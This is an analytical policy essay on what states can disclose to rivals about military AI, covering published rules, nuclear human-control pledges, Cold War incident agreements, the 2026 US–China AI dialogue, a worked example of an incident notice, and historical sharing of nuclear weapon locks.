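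Endorsing such a text reveals almost nothing about a state's military capabilities, because states with very different capabilities endorse the same words. Iceland, which has no army, is one of the endorsers. A widely adopted template for swarm rules would reveal nothing for the same reason. The drawback is that the wording has to be acceptable to every endorser. An early version from February 2023 included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which the November version dropped.

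The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced texts of the same kind. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action". The hosts did not invite Russia to either summit. At the third, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea but not the United States or China.

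The A Coruña text encouraged states to share information about their national oversight of military AI where this was consistent with national security. The texts had become more demanding, which may partly explain why China signed only the vaguest of the three. This explains the American refusal less well, because the United States had already endorsed the fairly detailed Seoul text and written much of the same content into the Political Declaration. The main change between 2024 and 2026 was in the US government.

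### The promise about nuclear launch

Rivals have agreed most easily on a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons.

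Two of the three also made the promise separately that year. Britain's Defence AI Strategy, published in June, committed the government to human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published in October, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

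In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same statement. China partly did so that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the American account of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two leaders also called for care and responsibility in developing military AI. Russia has not joined any of these statements. The Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting in September 2026 included the broader idea that AI must stay under human control.

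The pledge was easy to share because it mentions no missile, satellite or program, so a country with AI throughout its command system could make it in the same words as one with forty-year-old computers.

It also didn't require the leaders to give up anything they wanted to keep. No president is eager to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi heads the commission that commands China's armed forces, and the Communist Party treats control of the army as the basis of its rule. Lonergan notes that China sees the dangers of AI as a matter of party security as well as international security. Software that could start a nuclear war without the party's leader would threaten both.

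The Lima pledge does not cover what happens before the decision. Suppose satellites detect several hot plumes. One program classifies them as missiles rather than burning gas wells, another calculates where they will land, and a third ranks the possible responses. A president then has a few minutes to choose. Because a human makes the choice, the pledge is kept even if AI supplied every fact behind that choice.

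The 2022 wording goes further than the Lima wording, which covers only the decision itself. It also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, which on a natural reading include warning and analysis. The Chinese side may have refused the longer wording, or neither side may have pressed for it; public accounts don't show which. The 2022 wording still leaves room for interpretation, because nobody has published a list of the critical actions, and an officer who glances at a screen before pressing "confirm" arguably meets the requirement for human involvement.

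A state could make its published rules on AI in early warning more specific, but the added detail can reveal weaknesses. If the United States promised that an officer, and never a program, would decide whether an infrared signal was a missile, it would tell an attacker that this step depends on a person who may be tired. Vague rules protect the warning system but leave other countries guessing about its use of AI, and I suspect any wording clear enough to inform them would also help an attacker.

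The American pledge has at least some basis outside the framework that Trump's memorandum replaced. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy too covers the execution of those decisions but not the advice that informs them.

### Who publishes procedures, and who publishes principles

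Britain, like the United States, publishes procedures. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of instructions for its staff and the armed forces. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties at each stage of a system's life, from planning to retirement. Each main part of the organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, project teams must assess ethical risks, and the riskiest projects go to senior officials and ministers. The instructions set out these responsibilities but don't specify how often a system may be wrong.

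China set out its principles for military AI in a position paper presented at UN weapons talks in December 2021. It urged all countries, especially major ones, to develop the technology prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage, and to keep weapon systems under human control. It also warned, in a passage Lonergan quotes, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and weaken trust between states. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control takes much the same position. Neither document explains which Chinese office approves an AI weapon or what tests the weapon must pass.

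China has been more exact about what it would ban. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn on its own to exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to qualify. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't aim or switch off, so China could publish such a precise definition without revealing anything about its arsenal, and probably without giving up anything in it.

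| Document | Most detailed level | What it leaves out | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Procedure | Pass marks, test conditions, names of weapons reviewed | Update due in September 2026, release unconfirmed |
| US framework of October 2024 | Rule, with some procedure | Which systems the rules affected | Almost certainly rescinded in June 2026 |
| US NSPM-11 | Mostly principle | Contents of the classified annex | Replaced the 2024 memorandum |
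| UK JSP 936 | Procedure | Error rates, results for particular systems | Issued November 2024 |
| Political Declaration | Principle and general rules | How each state carries them out | Non-binding, 58 endorsers by November 2024 |
| China's position paper | Principle | Responsible offices, tests, approvals | White paper of 2025 takes the same line |
| Nuclear pledge of 2022 | Rule | Which actions count as critical | Non-binding |
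| Nuclear pledge of 2024 | Rule | Warning, analysis and advice by AI | Non-binding |

Part of the difference comes from domestic politics. Thousands of officials and contractors have to follow a document like the American Directive 3000.09 or the British JSP 936, which makes it awkward to keep secret. Legislators, courts and newspapers in both countries also ask to see the rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more openness about the American directive to promote trust and accountability. A Chinese ministry faces no comparable pressure from its public.

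Chinese specialists give another explanation, which they developed for nuclear weapons. Li Bin, an arms-control scholar at Tsinghua University, has argued that China's small nuclear force was safer because its enemies did not know how many missiles it had. An attacker who is unsure of the number can't be confident of destroying them all. On this view, openness favours the stronger side, which loses less by revealing its forces. Chinese officials therefore put openness about intentions ahead of openness about numbers, and cite China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as proof that it is open about its intentions.

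Li's argument applies fairly well to AI. If Beijing believes that its military AI is behind America's, it gains by leaving the size of the gap uncertain, and it can publish a statement of principle that declares its intentions without revealing how much capability it has. Although the argument justifies hiding quantities, it doesn't obviously justify hiding which office approves a test, which the Pentagon has published for years with little apparent harm. Li was writing about missiles, so it is a guess that Chinese planners reason the same way about software.

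### Whether a published rule has exposed a capability

The Congressional Research Service's two-page briefing on Directive 3000.09 describes no case in which a rival learned of a weapon by reading a safety rule, which would be the clearest harm. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because such a short briefing would probably not mention one, and a rival that had learned something useful would keep quiet.

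Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The remark is informative when read alongside the directive. Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had the mix of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

The directive requires a review before formal development, which begins only after early design work, and another before operational use, which excludes experiments. Read with these definitions, the remark suggested that, waivers aside, the United States had no non-exempt autonomous weapon past the early design stage. It did not show whether prototypes existed. The rule alone had revealed none of this in seven years, and the inference was possible only because of one sentence about the rule's results.

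Human Rights Watch reports that when civil-society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, an official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". There may have been something to hide by then, or this official may have been more careful than the spokesperson who answered earlier. Either way, an analyst who had kept the earlier answer would have noticed the change. Officials can avoid this problem by declining to answer from the start, whether or not any weapon has been reviewed.

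Both versions of the directive exempt certain automatic defences, under human supervision, from the senior review. The 2012 version covered the defence of bases and vehicles with people in them, such as a warship facing a volley of missiles. This confirmed that the Pentagon thinks people may be too slow to respond to such attacks, but that was already apparent because the US Navy had been fitting its ships with Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, since 1980. In 2023 the Department of Defense added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Anyone comparing the two versions could also infer that it expected to deploy uncrewed ships with automatic defences. The navy had been testing large uncrewed ships in public for years, which supported the inference but also meant that it added little to what was already known.

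Intelligence services evidently think other states' AI rules are worth reading. In NSPM-11 the White House orders the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies" that threaten the United States. It isn't clear from the order what American analysts expect to find in these rules, but a ministry about to publish its own should assume that foreign analysts will be among the first readers.

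## Talks and incident notices between rivals

Anyone can read a published rule, including hackers and foreign armies. A state that wants to reassure one rival can instead talk to it privately and share things that few ministries would publish. Its officials can admit that a drone went astray without publicly embarrassing their minister. They can also answer questions, correct mistakes quickly, and notify the rival during an incident.

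Privacy does much less to protect military secrets, because the only reader is the rival the state is hiding them from. A ministry that redacts its test conditions from public documents has no reason to send them privately to that rival. The rival may also leak a message or use the talks to gather intelligence. Citizens, meanwhile, can't hold their government to a promise they haven't seen.

### What Washington and Moscow told each other

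During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem by telling each other what their forces were doing or were about to do, while saying little about their capabilities.

In Article 1 of a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both would have done so anyway, so the two rivals were in effect making the same unilateral commitment in one text. They shared only the principle and did not have to describe their safeguards.

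The other articles called mostly for notices. Each country would tell the other at once about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that created such a risk. It would also announce any planned missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The number, design and position of the weapons stayed secret. A report of an unidentified object would have revealed a little, since it would have shown that the warning system could detect the object.

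There is little public evidence that anyone used the accident clause. In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 off Bermuda, and Moscow promptly told Washington that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It is unclear whether Soviet officials had the 1971 agreement in mind. The accident was also easy to disclose, because a burning submarine on the surface is hard to hide.

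The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with warships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres, and refrain from aiming guns or missile launchers at them in mock attacks. Each navy gave several days' notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident the two sides exchanged information through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review incidents. Captains did not have to disclose their orders or the range of their radar. The agreement left out submerged submarines, whose positions both navies most wanted to hide.

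This agreement has a better record of use. By American counts, serious incidents fell from roughly a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty by the early 1980s, though improved relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the drop. The yearly meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement couldn't stop a navy that meant to collide. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

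In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow with a direct link for formal messages. A 1988 agreement required each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. Neither had to disclose the missile's payload, its accuracy or the result of the test. Russia promised to keep sending these notices when it suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023.

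A launch notice reveals little about the missile, because the other side's satellites will see the launch anyway. The notice adds that the launch is a test, which satellites can't see. A small drawback is that the rival can use the notice to send ships and aircraft to watch the flight. The notice also has to reach the people who monitor for launches. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, and their alarm led to the activation of President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

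### Applying the method to military AI

In the 2021 CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapt these precedents. They propose an incidents agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement. They also suggest marking such systems so that others can recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas. For nuclear forces, they propose strict human control over launch and a ban on uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons. Their milder suggestions include a code of conduct and regular talks between academics or officers.

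Their proposals on test and evaluation come closest to sharing a unilateral commitment. Governments could stress in public that testing matters, describe how they do it, and work towards common standards. A rival may use what it learns to improve its own weapons, and this risk is probably greater in private talks, where the rival's experts can ask follow-up questions.

The other measures have problems too. A navy can paint a false marking on a ship, and an accurate marking shows thieves that nobody is aboard. States are least likely to keep autonomous systems out of contested waters, where an accident would be most dangerous.

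A machine's conduct is harder to separate from its capabilities. A human captain who follows a distance rule still uses his judgment, so his opponent can't be sure what he will do, whereas a drone boat's rule is part of its program. If a state discloses that its boats always turn away 500 metres from another vessel, a rival can use fishing boats to herd them off their patrol. The state could lower this risk by disclosing only that its boats never deliberately come closer than, for example, 500 metres, and keeping secret the distance at which they turn.

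China and the United States already have a channel for discussing conduct at sea, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Officers from both sides met under it in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how well their forces had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In a report on uncrewed systems, CNAS (2024) saw promise in building on such safety rules, though it found that successful confidence-building measures had been rare. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* illustrates the need with an opening scenario in which an American carrier group sails into a part of the South China Sea where China has deployed many uncrewed ships and aircraft.

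The maritime talks have been less durable than the earlier ones with the Soviet Union. China suspended them in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, as UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* recounts. A dispute over Taiwan, where the two navies are most likely to clash, had closed the channel for twenty months.

A proposal in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, would go beyond disclosing conduct by having governments exchange the results of model evaluations and of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack an AI system to find out how it fails. Governments would find it hard to disclose results without going on to disclose evidence. Suppose testers report that a model helped them plan a cyberattack in 12% of attempts. The figure describes a flaw in the model's safeguards, but it also shows that the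 model can plan cyberattacks. A rival that wanted to check the figure would ask for the prompts that worked, which anyone with access to the model could then reuse. This may be tolerable for a company's chatbot, because the company can fix the flaw before sharing the report, but the same report on a targeting system would give a rival a list of its weaknesses.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

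American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had climate talks, while the United States treated them as a way to manage a dangerous technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Biden and Xi did, however, issue their statement on nuclear launch in 2024.

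Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead for the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that September. Lonergan writes that American officials there proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents relevant to national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

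Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. This made finance and trade officials responsible for the subject. They can discuss what companies do with their models, but they probably know little about the software in their own armies' weapons. They are therefore less likely to leak military secrets by accident or to give useful answers about military AI.

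Xi visited the White House later that month, and each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost the same but uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

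The word "superintelligence" in the American name could matter in a crisis. Researchers have long used it for AI that far surpasses people. A drone's autopilot does not meet that description, so an official who took the name literally might decide that the channel did not cover a stray drone. Neither text defines an incident, which is a larger gap. Lonergan also quotes another Chinese account, in which the two countries would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", a phrase that the American wording lacks.

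In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would reach the procedure level, one step short of the results in the Lawfare proposal. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, covers the same speech and mentions shared risks and the need to prevent misunderstandings, but not testing.

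Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent understood afterward that people should be involved in any major military operation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention the military. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Early press reports of the summit describe neither an exchange of testing practices nor a working incident channel. Officials may have exchanged something through a private channel without announcing it.

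### How much more the channel could carry

This would be little arms control for three summits in a year, but Lonergan argues that it is more useful to ask how the talks can build confidence. Each government sees AI as central to its rivalry with the other, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Each also fears what AI might do in a crisis, above all where it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Talks that make accidents easier to interpret address that fear without asking either side to slow down. On this view, the talks succeed if a US president who hears about a malfunctioning Chinese drone is less likely to mistake it for an attack, even if China builds as many drones as before.

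Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on, VOA reported. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid agreements that might slow it down. McGuire still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, the two sides have since gone slightly beyond what they agreed in September by adding an unwritten principle.

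Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, suggests that the two countries share terms for AI risks but not the parameters of their models. *Parameters* are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, so sharing them would give away the capability itself. Agreeing on what "loss of control" means gives away almost nothing, and it would be useful because two governments that define an incident differently will send each other confusing notices.

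A state can easily defend sharing terms and refusing to share parameters. The difficult choices concern what falls in between, such as test procedures, failure rates and incident logs, and Liu's formula doesn't settle those. Even agreeing on vocabulary takes work. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

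Unofficial meetings between experts, known as *Track II* talks, have done some of the preparatory work. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, Chinese and American scientists and policy specialists have kept meeting quietly over the past few years to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks, terminology and confidence-building measures. These experts can compare definitions without committing their governments. Most of them have no military secrets to reveal, so they also can't say what an army would report.

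Experts also disagree about how much such measures can achieve while the two governments distrust each other. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, argues that confidence-building between China and the United States has to overcome the *security dilemma*, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. An incident channel is vulnerable to this because a government that suspects the other side of using incident reports to find weaknesses will send fewer of them, and the other side will then suspect it of hiding incidents. Triolo says in VOA's report that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

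### One incident notice, field by field

Suppose the invented state from the earlier sections flies uncrewed patrol aircraft near its border, with AI choosing their routes. An unarmed aircraft loses satellite navigation, mistakes one river for another and flies 12 kilometres into the rival's airspace. The operator orders it home, but the radio link is down for six minutes.

The state first has to decide whether the stray aircraft calls for a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the US–China channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The aircraft would not meet that standard, because it has harmed nobody, or the 1971 threshold of a risk of nuclear war. Yet the rival's air defence crews may be minutes from treating it as an attack. For military systems, a better rule would be to send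 a notice when an AI system does something that nobody ordered and that the rival could mistake for a hostile act.

A state also can't report a failure to anyone else until someone inside the state reports it. Triolo makes this point about companies, which would need a legal duty to tell their governments about serious incidents. In an army, the duty falls on the operator, who may prefer to recover the aircraft and keep quiet.

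A full notice might contain seven fields.

| Field | The state's entry | What the rival learns about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | "It crossed the border near marker 40 at 06:12." | Nothing, if radar tracked the aircraft. Otherwise, that it can get past the radar. |
| Type | "Uncrewed patrol aircraft, no weapons." | That the state flies this type here |
| Intent | "Nobody ordered the crossing." | That the aircraft can go somewhere its operator did not choose |
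| Status | "The operator regained control at 06:18 and is bringing it home." | That the link can fail for six minutes, and that the aircraft flies on when it does |
| Cause | "It lost satellite navigation and misread a river." | How to lead the next one astray |
| Remedy | "We have grounded this type until Friday." | When the border has fewer patrols |
| Contact | "Call the duty officer. Next update at 07:00." | Almost nothing |

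The first four fields and the last are the ones that might prevent a shooting, and they reveal little because the rival can see most of the facts on its own radar, much as it can see a missile launch. The notice adds that the flight was a mistake. The state could write "under control again" and leave out the times, although a radar crew that watched the aircraft turn round could probably guess them.

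The cause of the incident is a much more valuable secret. If the rival was jamming satellite navigation that morning, stating the cause would confirm that the jamming worked and show how the aircraft behaves when it loses the signal. Even a choice between "technical fault" and "outside interference" would give the rival a clue. The rival's air defence crews don't need the cause in the first ten minutes, so the state can leave it out of the first message and decide later how much to add.

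The remedy is harder to choose, because the rival wants some sign that the incident won't happen again. Grounding every aircraft of that type would reassure the rival, but it would also reveal a gap in the patrols. The state could instead promise to keep all its patrol aircraft at least 20 kilometres from the border for a week. The rival can check this by radar, and the state doesn't have to reveal which aircraft are out of service. However, the state would see less of what happens near the border.

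Repeated notices reveal more than a single one. If the rival counts 2,000 patrol flights in a year and receives four notices, it can estimate that about one flight in 500 crosses the border by mistake. It could not have made this estimate from radar alone, which doesn't show whether a crossing was a mistake or spying. The state may be tempted to pass off a spy flight as a mistake, but if the fourth "lost" aircraft flies over the same air base as the other three, the rival will stop believing the notices.

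The notice also needs a channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends a voluntary one for risks that both countries share, including malfunctions and unintended effects across borders. Hostile acts attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run the channel, on the grounds that political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military ones, and the suspension of the maritime talks in 2022 supports this. But a civilian channel would be slow for the stray aircraft. The message would have to pass from the air force to a civilian office, then to its counterpart in the other country, and then to an air defence crew. A similar chain failed over the Norwegian rocket. A military incident probably needs a direct line between the two forces, with the civilian channel as a backup when that line is closed.

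The notice about the aircraft can leave out the cause because the rival can protect itself without knowing it. That is harder with software that breaks into computers, the trigger Triolo thinks likely for the US–China channel. If an AI agent from one country gets into a hospital's network in the other, the hospital's engineers need to know how it got in before they can be confident of keeping it out. Telling them would mean describing a method of attack, perhaps one that the sending government's own intelligence service also uses, so that government has a strong reason to send the notice late or leave the cause blank.

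## What nuclear-armed states told rivals about weapon safety

A state can tell a rival about an accident without revealing its cause, but to help the rival prevent accidents, it has to explain how a safeguard works. American officials have faced this problem several times with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They wanted Soviet bombs to have good locks, because an officer who fired a missile on his own could have started a war that neither government wanted, but they did not want to teach Soviet engineers how American bombs work.

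In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four US decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with other nuclear-armed states. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), which are locks against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It exchanged warhead safety techniques with Russia from 1994 to 2007. It withheld PAL technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

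A state has to reveal more to help a rival build weapon locks than to announce that its own weapons have them. Ding's cases are therefore a harder test than a state would face if it only shared an AI safety commitment, but they show what kinds of safeguards a government can describe to a rival.

### How the lock moved into the weapon

A nuclear weapon can't explode until electricity reaches certain parts inside it. An early permissive action link (PAL) was a switch that blocked the current until someone entered a short numerical code from a control box. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962, partly because allied crews handled many of those weapons and few American guards watched over them. An obvious weakness of the early locks was that a thief with tools, time and a wiring diagram might open the casing and run a wire around the switch.

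Engineers made the lock much harder to bypass by moving it deep into the warhead. Later permissive action links (PALs) take longer codes, and some disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. PALs also work with other safety parts. A *strong link* blocks the firing signal until it receives a pattern that stray electricity is very unlikely to imitate. A *weak link* fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong link can give way.

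An American could explain the early lock to a foreign engineer just by describing a coded switch in the arming circuit. Explaining a late one would mean saying where it sits, which parts it protects, what signal frees them and what happens when someone tampers with it. Those details would reveal much of the warhead's arming process and help anyone trying to get past the lock on a stolen American weapon.

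In Ding's explanation, a government can share a simple safety device as an idea and let the rival's engineers make their own version. A complex device depends on know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which they can hardly do without exposing the weapon around it. The engineers need to know each other well enough to judge what they can safely discuss.

### Two exchanges with Moscow

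In December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis ended, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly in Ann Arbor, Michigan, about the new locks on American nuclear weapons. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash, a network of scientists who discuss security informally across political divides. A 1963 meeting in Chicago gave the two sides another chance to discuss it.

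The commitment McNaughton disclosed was unilateral, because the United States was installing the locks whatever Moscow did. A Soviet planner could infer that some American weapons had lacked locks until then, and that crews would soon be unable to use those weapons until a code arrived. That gave him a reason to attack the people who held the codes or the lines that carried them. But the disclosure contained nothing that would help the Soviet Union build a better bomb. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), treats the episode as a precedent for AI. It describes the Americans as sharing basic designs that were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

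It's hard to tell how much the American effort changed Soviet practice. The Soviet Union did come to use coded locks, but its leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from launching without orders.

In the second exchange, held under a 1994 agreement called the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, American and Russian weapon scientists worked together on keeping warheads and nuclear material safe. They set rules in advance about what they could discuss, and kept mostly to general techniques and procedures. They had also been visiting each other's laboratories since 1992, so American engineers often knew the people who asked them awkward questions.

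American and Russian scientists also worked as rough equals, recalls Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with 45 or 46 for China, so a Russian who picked up a hint about warhead design probably gained less from it than a Chinese scientist would have.

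### What China asked for and what it revealed

China had asked for PALs before the 1990s case that Ding describes. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos in the 1970s, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Hecker writes that Department of Energy officials refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

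The request suggested that Chinese weapons lacked such locks, or at least had poor ones. Agnew also walked through the test tunnels and collected rock samples. Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground, and knowing it helps seismologists thousands of kilometres away estimate the size of a test. In 1990, the Chinese let five Americans visit Lop Nur, knowing that only two were full-fledged weapon scientists and that the other three had ties to foreign intelligence analysis.

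By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had learned enough about Chinese warheads to conclude that China relied on careful handling more than on safe design. The warheads apparently were not *one-point safe*, meaning that an accident that set off the ordinary explosive at a single point might have caused a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Hecker put these judgments in a white paper for the under secretary of energy. To a Chinese general, the paper would have been a list of his arsenal's weaknesses, compiled by people who had come to talk about cooperation.

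States could also cite safety to explain work that improved their weapons. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. China carried out a test that same week without telling the delegation. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate safer explosives, so the scientists' explanation was partly true.

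After the October visit, Hecker recommended cooperation in several areas, including weapon safety, which particularly interested his hosts. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and an interagency group supervised it. According to Hecker, most officials in Washington worried about espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

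The programme's most important event was a week-long demonstration of systems for guarding and counting nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998. A good inventory system can prevent theft without containing any information about how a warhead works, so it was much easier to share than a late-model permissive action link (PAL).

### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might seize one. They considered offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) but decided against it. The New York Times reported in 2007 that legal restrictions were the deciding reason, and that some officials had also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The United States instead sent other aid, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting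 nuclear material.

The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let Washington turn their weapons off. To rule this out, they would have had to take the lock apart and understand every component. Fitting it would have been just as awkward, because later permissive action links (PALs) have to match the warhead around them. American engineers could hardly have advised on the fit without learning about the Pakistani design. Sharing a complex safeguard can therefore reveal information about both sides' weapons.

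Sharing the idea for a safety device carries less of this risk than sharing the device. A state that hears about a coded switch can build its own without trusting a foreign part or showing anyone its warheads.

### Politics, law and the Cox Report

The simplest alternative to Ding's explanation, that the United States helped countries it got on with, does not explain the record well. American officials told Moscow about PALs around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, and refused them to Pakistan when it was a partner in the war in Afghanistan. The Chinese request failed in 1982, even though Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

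The law offers a better explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan doesn't qualify, so a lawyer could object to giving it a lock that made its arsenal more usable. The treaty didn't yet exist in 1962, and Russia qualifies as a nuclear-weapon state anyway. China fits this explanation less well because it first tested in 1964, so the ban did not obviously cover helping China. Officials who wanted to refuse may have used the treaty as a convenient reason.

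The Cox Report, a congressional investigation that accused China of stealing American warhead designs, better explains why cooperation with China ended than why the United States never shared PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Many people blame the report, and the programme with China did stop soon after the classified version appeared in January 1999. But the Department of Energy had refused to share PALs some 17 years earlier, and the State Department had limited the programme well before the investigation began.

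It did make cooperation very hard to restart. In the mid-2000s General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's weapon programme, demanded a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The word "beneficial" offended people who believed China had come to steal. It mattered to Chinese scientists because the Cox Report had led even their friends and relatives to think the scientists had copied their achievements.

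RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the difference between the cases largely to earlier contact. Experts who already knew each other made sharing with the Soviet Union work, and the lack of such ties impeded it with China and Pakistan. But by Hecker's account, American and Chinese scientists did have ties by 1994. He hoped to build more trust through basic research and then move on to weapon safety, much as Ding's theory would recommend. The US government restricted the contacts before he could try. Good relations between engineers seem necessary for sharing complex safeguards, but they are not enough when officials fear spies.

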